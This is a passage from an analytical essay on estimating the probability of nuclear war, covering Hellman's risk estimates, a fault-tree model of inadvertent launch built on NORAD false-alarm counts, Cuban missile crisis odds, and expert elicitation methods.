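In *How risky is nuclear optimism?*, Hellman (2011) proposed that Congress ask the National Academies for a risk analysis of deterrence. Congress ordered a study of nuclear risk in its defense act for fiscal year 2020. By the time Hellman (2020) submitted his *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he no longer thought an event tree was the best way to get a first estimate. James Scouras of the Applied Physics Laboratory had pointed out that an order-of-magnitude estimate, one good to the nearest power of ten, was more appropriate for the time being, and had warned that biases could easily affect the conclusion of a more detailed analysis.

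In the later chapter, Hellman still wants detailed studies but changes their design. He merges the first two inputs into a single rate of major crises, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. The merger loses nothing, since the number of initiating events canceled out. He also replaces intervals with probability distributions, which he would get by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgments from specialists.

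An interval such as 10% to 50% does not show which values are more likely. The ends of the 2008 range apply only if both guesses are off in the same direction. Suppose that every value from 10% to 50% is equally likely on each of the last two branches, and that the two values are independent. With a crisis rate of 2%, the average risk is then 0.18% a year, and a risk close to 0.02% is very unlikely. But a distribution adds information only if the specialists know something about which values are more likely.

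Hellman used to choose low figures to avoid seeming alarmist, but he now aims for the most accurate ones. He says another option is to estimate only how often major crises occur, not the chance that they end in war. That would answer the objection that the analysis concerns events that have never happened.

Hellman now estimates the annual risk by elimination. At 10% a year, the chance of going 60 years without a nuclear war would be less than one in 500, so 10% is almost surely too high. At 0.1% a year, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before war became likely. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would contain about 15 more, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. If 10% is too high and 0.1% too low, the power of ten between them is 1%, which he takes to cover about 0.3% to 3%. Over an 85-year life, the risk of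 nuclear war would be 25% at a third of a percent a year and 92% at 3% a year.

The upper limit is stronger because it comes from the historical record. Even at 5% a year, 66 years without nuclear war would happen only about 3% of the time. Hellman grants that 10% might need another look if the world has been as lucky as McNamara believed. The lower limit depends on how likely a major crisis is to end in war. If the chance is 10%, 15 crises would produce at least one war 79% of the time. If it is 1%, the product of the low estimates for the two branches in the 2008 model, the figure falls to 14%. In that case, major crises alone would not show that 0.1% a year is too low. The argument by elimination therefore needs the same judgment as the tree about how likely a major crisis is to end in war.

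Hellman (2022) has since put the chance that a crisis like 1962 escalates to full-scale war above 10%, saying that humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten of them. But one crisis in 66 years with a 10% chance of war comes to only 0.15% a year. For the annual risk to reach 1%, about two in three major crises would have to end in war, or much of the risk would have to come from other sources.

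Some of the risk may come from smaller crises, but these are hard to count. Hellman concedes that crises, unlike pumps, do not simply work or fail, and it is often hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous. His chapter lists six lesser crises between 2001 and 2016, including the Georgian war of 2008 and the conflict in Ukraine from 2014. It attributes them to the past two decades, which gives a rate of about 0.3 a year. In a debate with Vinton Cerf, he expected on the order of 100 in 1,000 years, or 0.1 a year. If one in 100 such crises ended in nuclear war, they would add 0.3% a year to the risk at the first rate and 0.1% at the second.

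Taking the figure halfway between two limits resembles the way Rasmussen's team chose one in a billion for the control rods, which Lewis's review group found arbitrary. Hellman needs much less precision than the rod calculation did, because he considers even 0.1% a year unacceptable. A reader who accepted at most 0.0001% a year would only need to be sure that the risk was higher than that. The argument is weaker against someone who thinks the true figure is 0.001% a year. Hellman replies that this would mean expecting deterrence to work for about 100,000 years, which he finds incredible.

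He has informally asked about 1,000 people over ten years, and the vast majority agreed that 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. But their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because nobody has seen as many nuclear crises as a handicapper has seen races.

### Using the tree without a total

Cerf agrees with Hellman that the danger is unacceptable but sees no need to put a number on it. In Hellman and Cerf (2021), *An existential discussion*, he argues that people can twist numbers to support any conclusion, that mathematical arguments confuse many readers, and that any risk of global nuclear war is too much. Hellman replies that general statements about danger give no way of deciding whether Schlesinger or McNamara was right. In his comments to the National Academies, he adds that an estimate would help in judging proposals such as ending the president's sole authority to order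 a nuclear attack, which some experts think would add to the danger. A change that would be reckless if the present risk were 0.0001% a year might be very attractive if it were 1%.

Even so, Hellman considers finding ways to reduce the risk at least as important as estimating it, and the tree can help with that even without an estimate of the total risk. When a reactor's main cooling fails and the backup starts, a risk analyst asks why the main system failed and whether there is an inexpensive way to make that rarer, though people tend to conclude that there was no danger. The same reasoning applies to crises. If the annual risk is the rate of major crises multiplied by the chance that one ends in war, halving the rate halves the risk, whether that chance is 1% or 50%. This assumes that whatever prevents half of the crises does not make leaders bolder in the rest.

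The missiles in Turkey are a good example of an early step whose danger someone noticed in time. In 1959, when the deployment was still a proposal, President Eisenhower compared it to the Soviet Union arming Mexico or Cuba, and said the United States might have to respond to such a move with military action. He nevertheless set the deployment in motion. On the first day of the Cuban crisis, Kennedy said Khrushchev's move was as if the United States had begun putting missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous", and his national security adviser reminded him that it had done so.

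A tree can also show how one danger increases another. Hellman points out that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would create an international crisis, raising the risk of war between the United States and Russia or China. He similarly worries that an ally who feels protected may provoke an enemy. These connections are hard to represent as a simple chain of steps. Toton, in another chapter of the Johns Hopkins volume, argues that the many nuclear states, with their different technology and security, now form a complex system in the formal sense, and that complex systems theory is the best way to study the risk.

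Orders issued before a crisis can create dangers that an analyst sees only by following the steps in sequence. On October 27, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace during an Arctic mission that had gone ahead despite the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters flew from Alaska to protect it. Because of the heightened alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of their ordinary ones, for use against Soviet bombers if war came. The U-2 got away before the fighters met, but until then individual pilots could effectively decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

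## Fault trees for false alarms and mistaken launch

Hellman's chain of crises leaves out the failures of missiles, sensors, computers and launch procedures that could start a nuclear war by mistake. These failures happen often enough for people to keep records, so this is the part of nuclear risk that most resembles reactor risk. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an accidental or unauthorized launch, a weapon's safeguards fail and it launches without an order from the country's leaders. In an inadvertent nuclear war, the leaders order a launch because they wrongly believe their country is under attack.

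### Safety analysis for the weapons

For the first kind of mistake, the US Department of Defense (DoD) uses the methods of reactor safety as a matter of routine. DoD's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of its safety manual, describes three kinds of study. One is PRA itself. Another, unauthorized launch analysis, looks for ways that someone could deliberately fire a weapon before receiving the order. The third, inadvertent launch analysis, looks for ways that a missile or bomb could launch or drop unintentionally, either in normal conditions or in a plausible accident. (The department's "inadvertent launch" therefore needs no leader, unlike an inadvertent nuclear war.)

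Analysts normally carry out an inadvertent launch analysis for every weapon system or launch platform once the design is detailed enough, and update it when the system changes. They usually use a fault tree or PRA to cover component failures, human actions and combinations of the two, though they do not always quantify the results. A safety group then uses the findings to judge whether the system meets the department's standards.

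Some of those standards are probabilities. The National Academies committee gives the example of "one-point safety", which requires that if something sets off a warhead's high explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. Engineers can work toward such a figure by testing explosives and calculating how a warhead behaves. But the committee notes that few studies looked in detail at how a weapons accident might lead to war if it happened during a crisis, when officials would have to decide what the explosion meant.

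### Waiting for a second sensor

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes the American warning system step by step. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. After a first detection, duty officers at the main command posts hold a missile display conference. If the threat looks serious, the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses warnings, calls a threat assessment conference. The last step is a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

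Waiting until both satellites and radar have detected a launch guards against anything that fools only one of them, but it takes time. A land-based missile arrives in 25 to 30 minutes, and Marsh calculates that the president would have roughly 14 to 20 minutes to decide. In an issue brief, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, says the president would have 12 at most. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast arrives in 9 to 12 minutes. Marsh calculates that waiting for the second sensor would then leave the president two and a half minutes at best and none at worst.

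Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) used a reliability model in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* to compare four launch policies for the United States. The policies range from launch on impact (waiting for the first warheads to land) to launch on warning (firing on the early signs of an attack), with launch under attack and launch on attack assessment in between. The model covered the sensors, communication links and computers used to warn leaders of an attack, and the steps for authorizing a launch, including permissive action links, the coded locks on the weapons. It also included what they called a "very crude" analysis of how well US forces would survive a first strike.

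For each policy, the model gave the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States could not respond to a real attack, because the warning and command system had malfunctioned or the attack had destroyed part of its forces. Shifting from launch on impact to an earlier launch raises the first probability and lowers the second. Paté-Cornell and Neu concluded that the method, though simple, gave a good grasp of some of the issues.

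The choice between AND and OR gates involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose that each of two sensor systems would independently miss a real attack one time in 100. If either can trigger a launch, the country misses an attack only when both fail, one time in 10,000, but a false alarm on either could start a war. If a launch requires both, two false alarms have to coincide, but the country misses an attack whenever either sensor fails, about one time in 50. Reactor designers have an easier choice because they can let any one sensor start an emergency pump, since an unnecessary start does little harm.

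### Counting false alarms

Marsh published NORAD's own counts of its conferences for seven years.

| Year | Routine missile conferences | Conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

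The false-alarm rate depends on which column an analyst uses. In a 1984 study that Marsh criticizes, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat, an average of 143 a year. Marsh counted only the six threat assessment conferences, or about one a year. She thought the rise in the third column reflected more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, and so did not show that the danger was growing.

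With one false alarm a year, the president could have to decide on nuclear war about once a year under a launch-on-warning policy. Under a launch-under-attack policy, this would happen only if two false alarms on different systems overlapped for long enough to carry out a launch order. Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive at random and asked how often a second would come within 27 minutes of the first (a 30-minute missile flight, less three minutes to launch). Since 27 minutes is about 0.005% of a year, such an overlap would happen about once in 19,000 years.

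That figure depends on the two alarms being independent, and the six alarms in the table are a reason to doubt that they are. In each case the sensor site's own display showed no sign of a launch, so the fault lay in the computers or communications that handled the data. The best-known alarms came from a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980. A fault of this kind can imitate a satellite detection and a radar detection at once, so it is a common-cause failure. If one false alarm in 100 imitated both, a double false alarm would happen about once a century instead of once in 19,000 years. Staff would still have a good chance of catching it by checking with the sensor sites, as they did with all six.

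### A fault tree for mistaken launch

Barrett and colleagues used the same counts to estimate the annual probability of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. The top event in their fault tree is a launch by either country in response to a mistaken warning. Below it, an OR gate joins launches in calm periods with launches in crises. Launches in calm periods have an AND gate because they require a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, the promotion of that alarm to a missile attack conference, and a decision to launch.

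The modelers treated each of the seven years as equally likely to be typical, which gave a four-in-seven chance that the rate was zero threat assessment conferences a year and a three-in-seven chance that it was two. They assumed that the Russian system had similar rates and that nothing important had changed since those years. The data were 30 years old in 2013 because NORAD had stopped releasing its counts in the mid-1980s. The rates may also be too high, since Marsh wrote that the same six alarms might not have led to any threat assessment conferences under the procedures of 1985.

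No American threat assessment conference is known to have led to a missile attack conference. To estimate the probability that one would, Barrett and colleagues started with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 and updated it on the number of threat assessment conferences that had not led to one. After *n* such conferences, the mean estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). Six conferences every seven years would make about 32 over 37 years, which gives a probability of about 3%.

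This formula makes the benefit of fewer false alarms look small. At 0.86 alarms a year and a 1 in 34 chance of promotion, alarms reach the president at a rate of about 2.5% a year. If there had been half as many alarms throughout, the rate would be 2.4%, because there would be less evidence that officers dismiss alarms and the estimated chance of promotion would be 1 in 18. Barrett and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect in the full model, where cutting the false-alarm rate reduced the risk less than proportionally.

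The tree also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that leaders mistake for an attack by the other country. At the median, ordinary false alarms reached leaders more than ten times as often. But this calculation assumes that a terrorist attack would coincide with a crisis only by chance, and the modelers acknowledge that terrorists might deliberately attack during one.

### Why a crisis makes false alarms more dangerous

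In a crisis, an alarm needs less supporting evidence to reach the president. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command expert whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already suggest that an attack was likely, so a false alarm from satellites or radar alone could be enough. NORAD also worried about sabotage, so it might treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. A crisis therefore satisfies one input to the AND gate that protects each country in calm periods, and it does so for both countries at once.

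For crises, the modelers therefore also counted missile display conferences, which are much more common, if officers could not resolve them before the time for a decision ran out. At the average rate, each country would have about eight of these conferences in a three-week crisis. The modelers assumed that officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve one and that the chance of it remaining unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5). If an alarm in Russia appeared to show land-based missiles, leaders might have 16 minutes to decide, and about one such alarm in 100 would still be unresolved by then. If it appeared to show a launch from a nearby submarine, they would have effectively no time, so almost every such alarm would still be unresolved.

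The modelers took the frequency of crises from Hellman. They considered 2% a year most likely, with limits of zero and 6%, and assumed that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. This averages little more than half a day of crisis per year, but accounts for about half of the estimated risk. In the model, a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day. The figures imply roughly one mistaken launch for every three crises, though because the published results are rounded, the ratio could be from one in five to more than one in two. Hellman had put the chance of any use of nuclear weapons in such a crisis at 10% to 50%, and false alarms alone would account for much of that.

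The higher risk in crises is mostly an assumption. According to a later RAND paper on inadvertent war between the two countries, analysts "generally" assume it. The only crisis as severe as those in the model happened in 1962, before the warning procedures that Barrett and colleagues describe were in place.

### The estimate and its uncertainty

Barrett and colleagues gave most inputs a range instead of a single value, then ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing new values from those ranges each time. The average annual probability was 2%, or one inadvertent war every 50 years. The median was 0.9%, and a minority of runs with very high figures raised the average above it. Ninety percent of the runs fell between 0.02% and 7%, a 350-fold range. If leaders would never believe an alarm in a calm period, the average falls to 1% and the 90% interval becomes 0.001% to 5%.

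This interval reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the tree omits important paths or that inputs vary together. The modelers thought their figures for crises and nuclear terrorism were probably too high, but that missing paths might make the total too low. They advised readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values.

They also checked their estimate against the historical record. There was no inadvertent nuclear war in the 37 years from 1975, so a model that predicted more than 8% a year would be hard to defend, but 2% a year is easily consistent with the record. Their median is close to Hellman's figure of about 1% a year, but his covers nuclear war from all causes and theirs covers only inadvertent war. The agreement is also weak evidence because they used his estimate of how often crises happen, and the half of their risk that comes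 from crises is roughly proportional to it.

### Two ways to reduce the risk

Barrett and colleagues tested two proposals. A RAND study by David Mosher and colleagues suggested that each country keep its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take about as long to arrive as land-based ones. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, suggested that each side secretly take its forces off alert for part of the time. An attacker would never know when the other side's forces were off alert, and a false alarm during those periods could not lead to a launch.

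| Measure | Median annual risk if leaders might launch in calm periods | Median annual risk if they would launch only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move them away | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country is off alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries are off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines helps most in crises, when an alarm that officers have not resolved in time can reach leaders on its own. If leaders would launch only in a crisis, the median risk falls tenfold when both countries move their submarines. Being off alert half the time cuts the risk roughly in half.

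Both measures could increase other dangers that the tree leaves out. A country that had promised to keep its submarines away could exploit the other side's trust to launch a surprise attack from close range. If one country learned to detect when the other was off alert, it might be tempted to strike first. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the three modelers worked, said that analysts should study the effects on other risks, including intentional nuclear war, before anyone recommended either measure. A paper from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, links a policy stalemate over such proposals to a general tension between preventing accidents and preventing deliberate use.

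### The leader's decision

At the last gate in the tree, a leader decides whether to believe the warning and launch. Sensor failures and conference counts can't be used to estimate the probability of a launch at this gate, so in the online appendix Barrett and colleagues used the same formula they had used for promotions. The one relevant case they found in a calm period was in 1995, when the Russian warning system mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine. Russian leaders considered retaliating but decided against it. One alarm without a launch gives an average probability of 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. They found no relevant case in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one in two.

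On average, then, a leader in the model responds to a serious false alarm by starting a nuclear war one time in three in calm periods and half the time in a crisis. The modelers said that the weakness of their approach might be most obvious here, and that such formulas are better at giving a range than a best estimate. The formula would also give a one in three chance of failure for a pump that had started successfully in its only test. An engineer could run the pump 100 more times, and the estimate would fall to about 1% if it always started, but nobody can test a president that way. The formula also treats the Norwegian rocket as a trial that could have ended in a launch, an assumption that depends on how close Russian leaders came to launching.

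The estimated risk is roughly proportional to the probability that leaders would launch in response to a serious false alarm. If they would launch in response to only one in 100, whether in calm periods or in crises, the average annual risk would fall from 2% to about 0.05%. At one in 1,000, it would be about 0.005%. The single alarm in 1995, which did not lead to a launch, is compatible with either of these launch rates, and also with one in three. Barrett and colleagues found that the launch probability was among the inputs with the most influence on the spread of results, along with decision times, the number of threat assessment conferences, and the share of alarms that seem to involve land-based missiles.

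The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the total. If the launch probabilities are too high by the same factor in calm and in crisis, correcting them lowers every median in the table by that factor and leaves the percentage reductions unchanged. The comparison assumes, however, that the measures do not change how leaders decide. A Russian president with 16 minutes to consider an alarm might be much less willing to launch than one with none, in which case moving the submarines would help more than the table shows. Barrett and colleagues counted only the benefit of giving officers more time to find out that the alarm was false.

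## Putting a probability on a leader's decision

Barrett and colleagues had to guess how a leader would respond to a false alarm. Several people involved in the Cuban missile crisis later described how likely war had seemed, and Hellman collects their accounts. C. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said that he and his colleagues "didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. According to the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy thought the odds of war were "somewhere between one out of three and even". Robert McNamara remembered thinking that he might not live out the week.

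The world had one crisis of that size in 66 years of deterrence, so the annual risk from such crises is the chance that one ends in war, divided by 66.

| Chance that a crisis like 1962 ends in war | Annual risk | Risk over an 85-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dillon, taken literally) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 (Bundy) | 0.015% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 3 (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.5% | 35% |
| 1 in 2 (Kennedy's higher figure) | 0.8% | 48% |

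None of these estimates gives a risk as high as Hellman's 1% a year. Unless much of the risk comes from elsewhere, about two in three such crises would have to end in war to reach that figure. At Bundy's odds, there would have to be a Cuban missile crisis every year.

Every additional year of records adds a little evidence about how often such crises occur, but a year without a crisis adds none about how they end.

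The participants were also answering different questions. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points out that Kennedy's odds were for the Soviets going to war, not specifically nuclear war. Bundy's estimate of up to one in 100, given in 1988, 26 years after the crisis, was for nuclear war. If the war Kennedy feared had only an even chance of turning nuclear, his range would fall to between one in six and one in four. Scouras doubts that the distinction matters much, because he thinks a conventional war begun by the Soviets would probably have escalated. Neither man knew about the nuclear torpedoes when he formed his estimate, although either might have allowed for unknown dangers. Scouras concludes that the evidence now available could support either man's figure.

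### What the odds could mean

A pump that fails one time in 100 will fail about ten times in 1,000 starts. To interpret a leader's odds the same way, an analyst needs a set of similar crises, and the answer depends on which crises are included. For example, Hellman's 25% chance that the Soviet submarine would fire its nuclear torpedo came from counting two officers. Andrew Bennett, in Scouras's volume, counts three officers who all had to agree, of whom only Vasili Arkhipov reportedly objected at first. Bennett asks whether the odds were therefore one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. If he usually did, the chance was much lower than either 25% or one in three.

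The other interpretation treats a probability as a person's willingness to bet. Jane Booker, who once led the statistics group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains it in the same volume. Someone who thinks an attack within three months is 90% likely should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens, and 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. On this view, Kennedy's one in three describes how he would have bet with the information he had. Dillon could give a very different figure without either man having made an arithmetic error.

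The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence about whether Bundy or Kennedy judged the odds better. Peace was 99% likely by Bundy's estimate and 50% likely by Kennedy's most pessimistic one, so a historian who first found the two estimates equally credible should now favor Bundy's by only about two to one.

Reactor analysts also used personal judgment, so an event tree can include a judgment-based probability for a leader's decision. But the result then depends on whose judgment the analyst used. Critics question whether anybody's judgment of a leader's choice is good enough to use.

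### No second trial

In *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (2017), Robert Steward, a mathematician and Air National Guard officer, sets out the statistical side of the objection that nobody can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. According to Steward, the event researchers want to predict is missing from the data, and very few pairs of rival states both have nuclear weapons.

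Steward's example is a study by Robert Rauchhaus, who compared pairs of nuclear-armed states with pairs in which neither state had nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus concluded, with 95% confidence, that the non-nuclear pairs were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war. If one group has had no wars, the ratio has no finite best estimate, and Steward says Rauchhaus ignored this problem. He also objects that Rauchhaus included many pairs of countries with little reason to fight each other. Bell and Miller later used a method that works even when a group has no events, and their results left the effect of nuclear weapons on such wars very uncertain.

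Even the count of zero is debatable, because India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought the short Kargil War in 1999. Counting that conflict as a war raises the total to one.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, made the objection more general in a 2009 report. In a passage quoted in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, JASON argued that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model. It recommended working on smaller, testable pieces of the problem instead. Reactor analysts do this when they break an accident down into failures of parts such as pumps and valves. Analysts of nuclear war can also test some pieces, such as sensors and warning procedures, but they cannot test how a leader will choose.

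### Choices that depend on how earlier ones were read

In principle, an event tree can account for one decision's effect on the next, because each branch probability depends on what came before. This is difficult with leaders because they respond to what they think the earlier events meant.

On October 23, 1962, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack the launch site. An analyst drawing an event tree that evening could reasonably have given retaliation a probability of 90% or more. Four days later a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, but Kennedy held back, which infuriated the military. Hellman suggests he did so because killing Soviet soldiers would have put Khrushchev under the same pressure to escalate that Kennedy now felt.

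Leaders can also interpret the same event differently at different times. In August 1962, an American B-52 carrying at least three thermonuclear weapons went off course over Alaska. It flew about 1,300 miles and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace before operators at an Alaskan radar station noticed the mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Soviet commanders would respond in a way that led to war 2% of the time if they thought such a bomber was lost, and 40% of the time if they thought it was attacking. If nine in ten commanders would assume in a quiet month that it was lost, the chance of war is about 6%. If they were evenly divided in late October, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the chance is 21%.

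What the Soviets believed in late October would have depended on what else they had seen. At four in the morning on October 26, the US Air Force launched a test missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California without telling Washington. Crews at the same base were preparing other missiles to carry nuclear warheads. Nobody knows whether the Soviets noticed the launch, or what they would have thought it was.

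Bennett counts twelve incidents in the Cuban missile crisis that could have led to the unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If leaders could interpret each incident in only two ways, there would be 4,096 possible histories, and the probability of the final decision could be different in each. Rasmussen's team also dealt with thousands of accident paths, but a pump behaves much the same way on most of them, so the analysts could reuse one failure rate.

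Edward Toton and James Scouras make a related objection in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*. They argue that deterrence can fail even though none of its components has failed. Their example is the slime mold, whose single cells normally live separately but begin to move together like one animal when food runs out. Biologists looked for special cells that directed the movement and found none. Two equations, one for the density of cells and one for a chemical the cells produce and follow, are enough to reproduce this behavior. Toton and Scouras think a war could similarly result from a series of decisions that each seemed sensible, and they compare this to an airliner that crashes after its pilots have made several individually reasonable choices. A fault tree that lists only broken parts and human errors would miss such a war.

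This argument is less damaging to PRA than it first appears. Toton and Scouras call a system complex if it has any one of five properties, such as having many parts or responding out of proportion to what caused the response. They count nuclear power plants and airliners as complex too, yet regulators have found PRA useful for reactors. Their point about people is harder to answer. Crews who handle nuclear weapons train for known problems and follow written procedures, whereas top leaders' decisions are "essentially improvisational". No document sets out which choice a president should make in a crisis.

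Toton and Scouras recommend building simple models of deterrence as a complex system, but they admit they do not know how anyone would check a model's predictions or whether adding detail would make those predictions more accurate. Putting a probability on a leader's decision in a PRA raises the same problems.

### Leaders who learn

Toton and Scouras also say that the superpowers learned from the 1962 crisis to avoid confronting each other directly, and that this helped keep the rest of the Cold War stable. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the crisis. If Toton and Scouras are right, the crisis that analysts use to estimate a rate of one in 66 years also lowered that rate. No crisis of that size occurred from 1963 to 2021, but that record alone is compatible with any rate from zero to about one in 20 years.

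Leaders might also have learned the more dangerous lesson that pressure works. Scouras thinks American nuclear superiority helped make the Soviets withdraw their missiles, though he notes that some historians disagree. A leader who believed this might apply more pressure next time. New nuclear powers may have to learn from their own experience. Bennett cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who found that states are more likely to challenge their rivals, and to be challenged, soon after they acquire nuclear weapons, and that the effect fades with experience. If so, the Soviet-American record would be a poor guide to a confrontation between newer nuclear states.

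Learning also affects calculations that extend an annual risk over many years. A constant risk of 1% a year makes war almost certain in the long run. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance that war ever happens is only about 18%. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of his volume, Scouras argues that long-run calculations need rethinking because the annual risk is unlikely to stay the same or rise for so long. He also distrusts projections more than about a decade ahead. But his objection does not show that the risk is falling, and he and Toton suggest elsewhere that a world with more nuclear powers could be more dangerous than the world of 1962.

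### Danger as a bargaining tool

Reactor analysts can assume that the staff want to avoid an accident, but in a nuclear crisis a leader may increase the danger deliberately. Thomas Schelling explained the reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to start a full nuclear war over a few missiles in Cuba is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a leader can take a step, such as a blockade or a nuclear alert, that creates some risk of war neither side fully controls. Each further step adds to that risk, and the side less willing to bear it gives way.

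Suppose a leader thinks war would be 200 times as bad as leaving the missiles in place. If pressure is sure to work unless it causes a war, he gains by accepting any risk of war up to about one in 200. Now suppose that better communications and stronger locks on the weapons halve the chance that any given move leads to war. He can then make moves that would once have carried a one in 100 risk and still face a risk of only one in 200. In that extreme case, the safeguards give him more bargaining power and leave the risk of war unchanged. A more cautious leader might use them to make the crisis safer, so an analyst would have to know which kind of leader was in charge to estimate the risk.

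Some leaders and planners have thought this way. Bennett lists a nuclear alert that President Nixon ordered in 1969, hoping to convince Soviet leaders that he might take radical steps in Vietnam. A 1995 report by the US Strategic Command, which Hellman quotes, advised against appearing too rational and said that it could help to frighten an enemy if some parts of the American government seemed "potentially 'out of control'".

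Strategists have disagreed even about whether a particular safeguard would make war more or less likely. Steward contrasts Schelling with the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn on missile defense. As Steward reads him, Kahn thought defenses would make a country a less attractive target. Schelling thought building them could provoke an attack, because a rival might strike before they were finished.

But PRA still has a use if Schelling is right. A threat that leaves something to chance works only if there is a real chance of losing control, for example through a false alarm or a frightened submarine captain. Analysts use fault trees to try to estimate the probability of such events. Lewis's review group wanted to know what in a near miss was truly random, and here the leader has deliberately left something to chance. An analyst might therefore estimate how dangerous a nuclear alert is once a leader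 has ordered it, even with no good way to estimate whether he will order it.

### Asking the experts

If nobody can measure how leaders choose, analysts can ask people who study leaders, but the record of such judgments is discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple statistical rules predicted better than the experts.

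Forecasts about nuclear weapons vary so widely that most of them must be far off. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Lugar's report emphasized the average of 29%, but the standard deviation, or how far answers typically fall from the average, was about 26 percentage points. Two years later the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 10% to 20% a year. No such attack has happened in the 19 years since. The probability of going that long without one is about 14% if the annual risk is 10%, and 1.4% if it is 20%. Garwin's figure may have been too high from the start, or warnings like his may have led governments to guard nuclear material better.

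Booker thinks the Lugar survey went wrong partly because the question was too broad. Specialists could imagine any attacker and any political situation, and nobody asked them what they had assumed. Two people who give the same high figure may still disagree, if one is thinking of terrorists and the other of war between states. She also criticizes people who put numbers on their own models, which she calls self-elicitation, because nobody checks their reasoning or biases. One of her examples is Hellman, who wrote the next chapter of the same volume.

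Formal expert elicitation is meant to reduce these problems. For a crisis like 1962, the interviewers would divide the question into parts and give each to people who know about it. One specialist might judge how soon a president would hear of a lost submarine, and another how Russian commanders would interpret a missile test. The interviewers would agree on definitions, ask for the reasoning behind each answer, and come back later to check that they had understood it. They would also ask for a range of values, though Booker warns that the ranges people are 90% sure of are often only a half or a third as wide as they should be. She advises against asking for probabilities unless the experts are used to them, since even statisticians estimate them badly. Betting odds or comparisons often work better.

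The interviewers also have to watch for people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. Booker's example is the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer. Soviet doctrine treated a nuclear exercise as useful cover for a surprise attack, so Soviet leaders suspected the Americans might be using Able Archer that way.

The estimated risk also depends on how the answers are combined. The ordinary average of Bundy's 1% and the middle of Kennedy's range, about 42%, is 21%, which implies an annual risk of 0.3%. Their geometric mean, the method Rasmussen's team used for the control rods, is 6.5%, which implies an annual risk of 0.1%. If Dillon's zero is included, the geometric mean is zero, which implies no risk, whatever the other answers are. Booker would usually show decision-makers the whole spread of answers instead of forcing a consensus.

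The risk analyst Roger Cooke recommends testing experts and giving more weight to those who do well. Booker advises against this for nuclear deterrence, saying that it works only where feedback is quick, frequent and relevant, as it is for weather forecasters. Her reason is sound, but the lack of such feedback also means that nobody can tell whether careful elicitation has produced better answers about deterrence or only more carefully documented ones. When Scouras wrote *Reflections*, no analysis of deterrence failure had used formal elicitation. He adds that even the best interviewer can elicit only what experts know or can work out, and that many questions about deterrence are beyond them.

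### The case for estimating anyway

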